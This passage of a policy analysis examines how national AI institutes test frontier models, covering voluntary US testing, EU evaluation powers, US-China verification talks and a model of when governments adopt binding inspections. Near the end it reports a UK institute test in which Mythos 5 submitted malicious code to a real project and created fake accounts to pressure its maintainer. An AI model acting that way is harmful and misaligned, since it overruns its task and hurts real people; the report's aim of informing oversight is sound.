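Evaluators can also learn from colleagues abroad. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed the 2024 partnership between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will set up regular exchanges on the capabilities of advanced models, new risks and evaluation methods, and will work on compatible security standards. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement gives no numbers or dates for either.

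If the exchanges happen, evaluators could learn the kind of judgement that guidance documents leave out. A Canadian evaluator who spent six months in London would see how the British team chooses its attacks, when it gives up and how it argues about a doubtful result. The two institutes would also learn how they differ before a disputed test made those differences matter.

Developers could limit what such a visitor sees. A company that has given the British institute access to an unreleased model may not want Canadian officials to examine it. Australia has dealt with this by approaching a developer directly. The Lowy Institute reports that, under a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government, Anthropic will take part in joint safety evaluations with the Australian institute, alongside the American, British and Japanese institutes.

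Britain and Canada also plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This is sensible for two governments that already exchange secrets, but only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union do not, so some members are likely to see evidence that others will have to take on trust.

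### How shared work could create trust

Officials who test models together for several years learn how competent their counterparts are. They rerun each other's tests to see whether they get the same scores, as the British, American and Singaporean teams did in the Network's pilot. They also know whom to call when a model does something alarming. Trust between technical staff can then become trust between governments, because a minister deciding whether to rely on a foreign institute's finding can ask officials who know the people behind it.

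Rerunning a partner's tests is better evidence of its competence than of its honesty. Suppose a partner distorts one result in ten, and a rerun would expose the distortion half of the time. Each check then has a 5% chance of catching the partner. The chance that 20 checks in a row find nothing is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of honesty. The chance falls below 5% only after about 60 checks.

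Even 60 checks would help only if the partner cheated at random. A government might report honestly for years, pass every check, and then lie about the one model that gave it a military advantage. Routine cooperation is therefore good evidence that an institute can do the work, but weak evidence of what its government will do when the stakes are high. This is why treaties between rivals give inspectors legal rights instead of relying on a partner's record.

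Shared work can still make those rights easier to agree on. Negotiators often fear that inspectors will be incompetent or will learn too much. Officials who have run joint tests can say from experience what an inspector needs to see and what can stay hidden.

### Two views of networks of officials

Legal scholars debated whether such cooperation leads to treaties long before anyone tested AI models. In *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002), Kal Raustiala studied networks through which securities, competition and environmental regulators dealt directly with their foreign counterparts. He found that experienced agencies passed their rules and practices to weaker ones abroad, which made the weaker agencies better able to regulate and national rules more alike.

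Raustiala thought networks would support treaties rather than replace them. States with similar rules have less to negotiate, and a state with a competent agency can carry out what it signs. Networks could also do useful work in fields where governments were not yet ready for a treaty.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more sceptical in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He examined networks of banking, securities and competition regulators and argued that their members respond to political pressure at home. When an international standard would hurt a country's own firms, its regulator has reason to resist it or apply it loosely. The networks had no good way to settle conflicts over who gains and who loses, or to monitor and enforce their agreements. Powerful countries often prevailed in such conflicts. For example, the 1988 agreement on how much capital banks must hold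 followed a separate deal between American and British regulators, which put pressure on the other countries to join.

Both can be right, because they describe different problems. When everyone gains from using the same method, as with a common format for recording tests, officials mainly need time together and technical skill. But a limit on how powerful a model may be would burden some countries more than others and give them a reason to cheat. The Network's record fits this distinction, since its members have agreed on how to record and report tests but not on what score would show that a model is too dangerous.

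Verdier's argument is stronger against relying on the Network in place of a treaty than against the idea that the Network prepares for one, since a treaty would bring the enforcement he found missing. Raustiala's argument applies only if a lack of skill or of common rules is part of what prevents a treaty. That is plausible for Kenya, which could hardly judge an inspection report today without outside help. It is much less plausible for China and the United States, which have excellent AI researchers and disagree about who should lead.

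### Allies and rivals

Most of the Network's members were already on friendly terms, and some, such as Britain and Canada, trusted each other without needing joint tests. The trust that members build through the Network does not extend to China.

The Lowy Institute adds that even a member country is less trusted as a verifier if it has leading AI developers, because its inspectors could go easy on their own companies or use a visit to spy on rivals. This counts against the two institutes with the longest experience. The British institute's staff also includes people from the intelligence services, and its interim director in 2026, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. That background is useful for handling secrets, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese company that had to let him in.

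Countries without leading developers may therefore be more acceptable as inspectors. The Lowy Institute proposes Australia but concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust it equally because it is a US ally. Singapore might do better because it has no formal alliance with either power and has led much of the Network's joint testing. If Singaporean evaluators ever served on inspections in both countries, the practice they gained in that testing would be one of the Network's most direct contributions to a treaty.

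### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to talk outside the Network. An earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Those talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. New ones followed from the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over AI leaves such talks vulnerable to concerns about each side's intentions, access, verification and security.

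Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Later that month, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

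The channel is still little more than an intention. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These gaps matter because someone has to decide quickly whether a warning is genuine. Trained evaluators could do that, but the most visible figures in the talks so far have been trade and finance officials.

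On 10 November, ahead of the next summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Such an exchange would resemble the Network's early work. It would not give either side a right to test the other's models, but it might show whether American and Chinese evaluators agree on what counts as a dangerous result.

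Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither report mentions testing, inspections or a November session of the dialogue.

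A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would also be very hard to verify. An inspector, however skilled at testing language models, could see that a weapon had a button for human approval, but not whether anyone would wait for that approval in wartime.

Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cooperation on safety can survive such competition, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union. But if the talks remain tied to trade negotiations, either side could suspend them over a dispute unrelated to safety.

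### Research that both sides could trust

Five days after the summit, Chinese and Western researchers published a more ambitious plan. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI safety. They begin with lessons from past cooperation, then consider how to turn broad goals into claims specific enough to verify. For example, "this model is safe" is too vague for an inspector, but evidence could confirm or refute the claim that "this data centre did not train a model above the agreed limit".

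The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verifying such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The names broadly suggest checks by people, technical evidence that a computation took place as declared, and safeguards built into chips and data centres. The institutes' experience is most relevant to oversight, while the other two approaches depend more on cryptographers and hardware engineers.

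Shih and colleagues also propose research on verification that both countries can trust. If American engineers alone designed a monitoring device for Chinese data centres, the Chinese government would suspect that it could be used for spying, and Americans would suspect the same of a Chinese device. Each side would want to examine the design, choose some of the finished devices at random and take them apart. The engineers could begin with older chips and models that are no longer secret, so that a failure would reveal little. States similarly tried out inspections before they agreed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

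*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a possible system that combines special verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that all parties have verified. The separate centre would check sensitive information without revealing it. The report argues that near-term research and government policy can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security, and so more likely.

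Joint research would reach the governments that the Network leaves out, but it also has limits. Shih and colleagues cannot commit either government to anything, and they acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that workable arrangements will require more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry. But their paper shows that researchers from both countries can discuss verification in detail while their governments are still deciding what counts as an incident.

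### The American centre and the White House

Foreign governments' trust in an institute also depends on its position within its own government. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the American centre to report informally to one of its offices. The report cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The earlier report about moving three senior officials also raises doubts about the centre's independence, but neither report shows that anyone has changed a test result.

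The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen at once, because a director with access to the president can get a warning heard but may also need permission to publish it.

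Closeness to political leaders does not by itself discredit an institute. The British one belongs to a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But it still publishes much of its research, so partners can compare some of its findings with their own. By November, the American centre's partners could no longer do this, and an informal reporting line makes it harder for them to know who has approved a result. Trust could suffer before any interference takes place, since an ally that receives an unexpectedly mild assessment will wonder why.

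The change probably matters less to China. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American agency's findings about American companies even if the agency were fully independent in law, just as the US government would not rely on a Chinese institute. A treaty body would have to employ its own inspectors and protect them from the governments that trained them. It would also have to offer them secure careers. Otherwise, the most experienced inspectors would remain subject to recall by their governments or would leave for the companies they had inspected.

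## Testing by developer consent, and whether it becomes the norm

An independent inspectorate would need a right to examine AI models. In the United States and Britain, the developer usually decides whether government testers see a model before its release. If officials and companies come to regard testing by consent as normal, negotiators may find it harder to agree on compulsory inspections.

### An American test from agreement to report

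Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models.

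The aims of the agreements changed when the government changed. In 2024 the institute wanted to study safety risks and ways to reduce them, and planned to work closely with its British counterpart on suggestions for the companies. The 2026 announcement is about national security and international competition and does not mention Britain. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department took the details off its website within a week of the announcement.

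On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a common framework for such tests within 60 days. They finished on time and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore have to piece the procedure together from the president's order, the centre's announcements and press reports.

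Under the order, reproduced in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a company can start the process by asking the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. But officials cannot run that test on an unreleased model until the company gives them access, so if the company never asks, the government may never decide whether the model is covered. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either, and it excludes open models, which anyone can download.

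The company then supplies a version of the model. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, which can hide what it is able to do. Developers therefore often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST reports. Testing these models shows how dangerous they would be if their safeguards failed. Evaluators also need the version that customers will use, to find out how easily the safeguards fail. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing at that stage means the results apply to the actual product, but the company has less time to fix problems, and its own staff may have been using earlier versions that no official has examined.

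The government gets the model for up to 30 days. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes this as a period before public release, but in the order it comes before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public might get the model even later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says a draft from May allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14.

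If a thorough test takes 12 person-weeks, three evaluators can complete it in 30 days, while a 14-day limit would require six. Even with the extra staff, 14 days may be too short if the evaluators find a serious weakness in the second week, because the company needs time to correct it and the evaluators need time to test the correction.

Various administration officials, rather than a single office, carry out the review, and experts from several agencies may take part in the tests and comment on the results. The framework reportedly requires high-security storage for the models, limits on which employees have access, and detailed logs of who uses them. The order lets officials share their assessments of the models' hacking ability with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not require them to tell the public, Congress or foreign institutes anything.

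It is also unclear who may publish the results. Neither of the centre's announcements explains this, and the order provides for nondisclosure requirements. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the White House confirmed the framework was complete, it did not immediately say how officials would report results or what measures they would use. An ally or a rival developer might therefore never learn that a model had done badly.

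The announcements do not set out how a company or the government can end an agreement. Under the order, a developer can decline to submit a model. The section on testing does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models, and a company could not go to court to make the government test one. Congress could change all of this by law.

### Government pressure on developers

An American company that refuses a test can still face other government powers. Ten days after the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to a summary of a University of Surrey paper. The government did not publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations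 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relied on Anthropic's description, which mentioned only "national security authorities" as the legal basis.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners, SC Media UK reported. The government then worked closely with OpenAI until the model's debut on 9 July.

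A developer that knows the government can interrupt its sales has a strong reason to cooperate with a test that the law does not require. The American system is therefore less voluntary than the order suggests, but it is still far from binding verification. The directive had a heavy consequence, yet Anthropic had broken no published rule, and no procedure let an inspector choose what to examine. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

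The directive also affected Britain and the European Union. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A foreign institute that wants to test an American model may therefore need the company to agree and the American government not to block access.

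### Britain and Mythos 5.1

The British institute works through agreements with individual companies, and for several years the largest ones gave it early access to their models. But according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites a Financial Times report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to the institute, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The model has relaxed safeguards, and its users belong to Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their software.

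*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called the report "just the start of what is to come". McBride considers a British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

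Anthropic did not respond to ITPro's request for comment, and its reasons for the refusal are unclear. It may have feared another American directive, or it may have wanted to release the model quickly. The White House framework could make such refusals more common, because developers and the government are to choose the trusted partners for early access together. In August, Axios reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments would qualify.

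The University of Surrey paper recommends that countries such as Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from the United States would protect the British institute against a sudden export ban. But a company could still refuse access unless American law also required developers to cooperate.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

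The European Union belongs to the Network and, unlike the British and American institutes, has a legal right to examine a developer's model. Article 92 of the Artificial Intelligence Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.

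The AI Office must first consult a board of member states, and may discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with the company. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is a connection that lets other software use a model. The Commission's request must give reasons, set a deadline and state the possible fine. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

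A developer that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025 under a voluntary code of practice, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, but these did not lead to access when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it to a small group of mostly American companies. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that by May the Commission had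 been trying to get access for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing its comparable model with the AI Office.

A Commission spokesperson responded that once enforcement began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The American export ban followed eleven days later. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to any access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

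ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The published accounts describe months of talks, not a formal request under Article 92, and ENISA is separate from the AI Office. The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but the company made its offer two months before the power took effect and after OpenAI had shared its model, so other pressures could explain the offer equally well.

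Article 92 also has a significant gap, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the European market. The Commission therefore has no clear right to examine a model that a company is still preparing or has released only in the United States. The voluntary American tests cover such models, so American evaluators can examine a model before the Commission has a clear right to do so.

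### Voluntary tests and binding inspections compared

The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter than European law. In a challenge inspection, one member state can ask the treaty organisation to inspect a site in another. The organisation's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority. Otherwise the inspected state must let the inspectors in.

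| | American voluntary test | EU evaluation under Article 92 | Challenge inspection for chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The developer approaches the government | The AI Office decides, after consulting member states | Any member state can request one |
| Choice of object | The developer offers a model and a version of it | The AI Office chooses a model that the Act covers | The requesting state names a site |
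| Notice | Both sides arrange the date; access lasts up to 30 days | The Commission sets a deadline in its request | The inspected state hears at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive |
| Depth of access | Whatever the developer agrees to, often with safeguards removed | API, other technical means and source code | The site, though the state may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty |
| Reporting | Officials and the developer see results; no duty to publish | Findings go to the Commission, which can order changes | All member states receive the final report |
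| Refusal | No penalty under the order | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No right to refuse; doing so breaches the treaty |

Voluntary testing is weakest on who can start a test and who can refuse one, because the developer controls both. It does better on depth, because a company that trusts the evaluators may remove safeguards and explain its methods, while a company under compulsion has reason to provide only what the law demands. Treaty negotiators could try to preserve some of this depth by requiring developers to supply a version of the model without safeguards, but they would find it harder to require helpful explanations.

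Advance notice of an inspection matters less for a finished model than for a chemical plant. Plant operators can remove evidence within hours, so inspectors need to arrive quickly. A developer that has released a model cannot undo the release, and evaluators can examine the same version weeks later if someone has kept a reliable copy. If a treaty limited training, however, inspectors would need to arrive at short notice, because a data centre's operators could stop a prohibited run and delete its records.

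A legal right to inspect can also go unused. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member state requested a challenge inspection, partly because an unfounded accusation would have been embarrassing. The Commission could likewise prefer negotiating with a large American company to threatening it with a fine. The legal right would still improve its position in those negotiations.

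### Dependence on the next invitation

Voluntary testing could become a norm in several ways, perhaps most obviously through the institutes' reliance on developers for access to new models. If evaluators embarrass a company, it can withhold its next model, so they may soften their reports or avoid requests the company would dislike. After some years, asking politely might seem the only proper way to approach a developer.

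There is good evidence that access depends on developers' goodwill. The British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, and European Commission officials spent months trying to obtain an earlier model. The Commission was seeking access it had never had, while the British institute lost access it was used to. The British case is more worrying for treaty advocates because it shows that years of technical cooperation do not guarantee an institute access to the next model.

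The evidence that dependence changes what evaluators report is much weaker. A rough calculation suggests why the effect might be small. Suppose an institute tests four models a year from each of five developers, and a harsh report on one developer raises the chance that it will refuse access for a year by 10 percentage points. The institute can then expect to lose 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 of its 20 annual tests, or 2%. If it valued all tests equally, it would probably not soften a serious finding to avoid that loss. But if that developer makes the most dangerous model, losing its tests could matter more than losing all the others.

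Refusals also put the developer under outside pressure. The Financial Times reported Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 within days, and British officials and technology journalists noticed. This pressure works best when outsiders know which models a company should have submitted. Under the White House framework, the threshold is classified and the text is secret, so a company could decline a test without anyone outside the process knowing. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

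### Staff and contracts built around cooperation

The American centre's role reinforces evaluators' habit of helping the companies they test. It is industry's main contact in the government for tests of commercial AI, and its agreements are meant to encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily. This work is useful, but it rewards staff for good relations with developers.

The companies also help write the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). This isn't necessarily improper, since developers know best how to store and run their models safely. They also may not have seen everything, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the August meeting that the same companies had not yet seen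 the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement by the end of the meeting.

Smaller developers had less opportunity to comment. In September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking for the framework to be published. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench their models and let them capture the regulator. The signatories came from different political camps and included the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

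These facts show who influences voluntary testing, but not that evaluators could not enforce a law. In June the American government restricted Anthropic's models and then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security. The technical work was probably much the same as after a voluntary test. Officials can therefore cooperate with a company while compelling it, as tax and food inspectors routinely do.

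The contracts have also proved flexible. The American centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI less than two years after signing them. A future government could renegotiate again to require notice of new models or gain a right to publish, if the companies agreed. If they refused, officials would know which terms a law would have to impose.

### Existing practice as a starting point for negotiators

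Governments often base new rules on what officials and companies already do, and the White House framework is a recent example. Semafor reported that people expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way, and Forlini thought the discussions were likely to formalise the government's existing work with developers. The framework is voluntary, but the law firm Taft advised companies that participation "may become an industry norm" (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

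In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary promises (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Companies can cite the accord and the framework when legislators propose compulsory tests, but this does not show whether such schemes have delayed laws.

The terms of a voluntary framework can also affect the details of a later binding rule. The 30-day limit is a compromise between the 90 days in the May draft and the 14 that some industry officials wanted. If Congress later made testing compulsory, a proposal for 60 days would seem to double the burden, although it would be a third shorter than the draft's limit. Likewise, a legislator who wanted to include open models would have to explain why the existing framework leaves them out.

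So far, however, the American examples show only that one voluntary arrangement can shape another. Nobody has yet negotiated an AI inspection treaty to compare with them. The European Union offers some evidence that consent need not become the norm, because in 2024 it adopted a compulsory power to evaluate models, although Britain was already testing by agreement. But European negotiators had settled most of the AI Act by December 2023, a month after the first institutes began. They had hardly any voluntary practice to copy, so their decision does not show that negotiators would resist a long-established one.

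The secrecy of the American framework may reduce its influence. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories pointed out that members of Congress need the full text to turn its safeguards into law. Foreign negotiators have the same problem. The participating companies know the terms and could argue for those they like, and legislators would struggle to check their claims.

American policy in 2026 also changed too often to look like a settled norm. Within about four months, the administration ordered a voluntary framework, banned foreign access to two models, lifted the ban, completed the framework in secret and obtained new promises from companies. Officials clearly did not feel bound to consult a developer before acting against it. A frightening incident could lead them to require tests just as quickly.

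### Tests and findings outside the developer's control

Evaluators don't need a developer's consent to test an open model, because they can download it and run it on their own computers. The American centre has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted. The Network's joint exercises also relied mostly on open models. Evaluators can choose which of these models to test, repeat the test as often as they like and publish the result without fear of losing access to the model.

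Institute staff have regularly tested models without the developers' involvement, which is a serious objection to the claim that institutes are learning to test only by invitation. This kind of testing is also the most relevant to China, since the American centre can examine an open Chinese model without any agreement between the two governments.

The method has limits, though. Evaluators get the model at the same time as everyone else, so they cannot warn of a danger before release, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. They also see only what the developer chose to publish. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could keep its strongest model closed. If the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, foreign institutes would lose most of their access to the most advanced Chinese systems.

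Evaluators have also criticised models they tested with developers' consent. The head of the British institute's red team publicly reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. In October the institute published a much more damaging account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute repeated the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

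The institute published this report a month after the news that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. An institute that wanted to regain the company's favour had strong reason to delay the report or make it vague. It did neither, which is the best available evidence that voluntary access does not always silence evaluators.

This is still only one case, and an unusual one. The test had affected people outside the institute, so the institute had to explain its own conduct as well as the model's. Silence would have been much harder to justify than after an ordinary test in which a model did badly but no outsiders were involved. Anthropic also published its own critical assessment of the incident, so the institute was not exposing something the company wanted to hide. A harder case would be a damaging result that a developer disputed and asked the institute not to publish.

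Mythos 5 behaved badly in the British test in July, and Anthropic withheld the next version in September. This timing does not establish that the test caused the refusal, which the export restrictions might also explain. But staff at other institutes may suspect that it did, and that could make them more careful.

### Consent and the law behind each member

Whether evaluators need a developer's consent depends mainly on the law of each member of the Network. The Network itself has no rule requiring consent, and its members have very different powers. The European Union did not have to leave when its power to evaluate models took effect in August 2026. Britain could likewise pass a law requiring developers to hand over models and still take part in joint exercises. If the Network closed, British and American evaluators would still need permission.

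Joint testing strengthens the role of consent because every institute that wants to test a closed model needs access to it, and a developer may agree to one government but not to ten. The member with the weakest legal position then limits what the group can do. The Network therefore has an incentive to use open models, or to test closed ones on terms that companies find comfortable.

European law would only partly solve this problem. If the Commission obtained a model under Article 92, it would have to protect the developer's confidential information. The Act allows it to exchange such information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. The British institute is not a regulator, so it probably could not receive the results this way. The Network's members could prepare for such cases by agreeing on confidentiality rules and on which body in each country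 may receive a report.

Governments could make voluntary testing less likely to become the norm by publishing the terms on which each institute obtains models and recording when a developer refuses. Neither step would require a treaty. Legislators could then see how often developers refuse, and negotiators would have evidence about which powers an inspectorate needs. Developers might object, and some could withdraw, but a withdrawal would be evidence for a compulsory rule.

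For most members, however, changing their own laws would not be enough. Many of the strongest closed models come from American companies, and the directive of June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off foreign users overnight. If Britain required Anthropic to submit a model and the United States forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law or withdraw the model from Britain. A treaty would therefore need to oblige the developer to cooperate and its home government to permit the inspection.

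## How voluntary programmes can delay binding rules

Governments will accept binding duties only if they think the current tests miss a serious danger. A voluntary programme can therefore delay a binding rule if it works well, or only appears to. Economists and political scientists have studied this effect mainly in environmental policy, where companies often promise to cut pollution while legislators consider forcing them to.

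### A model of benefits and costs

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a government adopts binding checks when their yearly benefit, B, exceeds their yearly cost, C. The benefit is the harm the checks would prevent. The cost includes inspectors' pay, the burden on companies and the political effort of passing a law or ratifying a treaty.

A voluntary network lowers the cost by an amount c, because methods and staff already exist. It also lowers the remaining benefit by an amount b, because voluntary tests already prevent some of the harm. The government then adopts binding checks if B − b is greater than C − c. With B = 10 and C = 12, three cases are possible:

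| Case | c | b | Remaining benefit | Remaining cost | Binding checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | Rejected |
| The network prevents little harm | 4 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Adopted |
| The network prevents much harm | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | Rejected |

When c is 4, binding checks pass only if b is less than 2. The network has to reduce the cost of inspections more than it reduces their benefit, by enough to close the original gap between the two.

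In the third case, the government would have rejected binding checks even without the network, so the rejection does not mean that the network did harm. The government also has some protection that it would otherwise lack. A network can block binding checks only where they would have passed without it. If B were 12 and C were 10, a government on its own would adopt them. A network with c = 1 and b = 5 would reduce the added benefit of binding checks to 7 and their cost to 9, so the government would reject them. That could still be sensible because, leaving aside the network's own cost, the government would gain 5 from voluntary tests, compared with 12 − 10 = 2 from binding checks alone.

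The main danger is that the government overrates its voluntary tests. Suppose c is 4 and the tests prevent only 1 unit of harm, but ministers believe they prevent 5. Ministers then postpone the binding checks because they expect a benefit of 5 at a cost of 8, when the true benefit is 9.

Overrating the tests does more harm if AI becomes more dangerous. Suppose B starts at 10 in year 0 and rises by 1 each year, and nothing else changes. A government that judged its tests correctly would adopt binding checks at once. One that overrated them would wait until year 4, when it would estimate the benefit of binding checks at 9 and their cost at 8. By then it would have missed net gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 10 in total. Without any network, it would have acted in year 3, so the network would have delayed binding checks by a year even though it made them cheaper.

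Governments have several reasons to overrate voluntary tests. When evaluators find a weakness and the developer fixes it, officials can point to a success, but a dangerous model that nobody submitted may leave no record. Voluntary tests also do nothing about secret training. If 4 of the 10 units of harm came from secret projects, binding checks would still have a benefit of at least 4, however good the tests of known models became. A minister who hears only that the government tests advanced AI may not realise that these tests miss secret projects.

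Voluntary tests can also make binding checks look more valuable. The British institute's report that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project gave governments evidence of a danger they might have underestimated. If such findings raised a government's estimate of B from 10 to 14, binding checks would pass by 9 to 8 even with b = 5.

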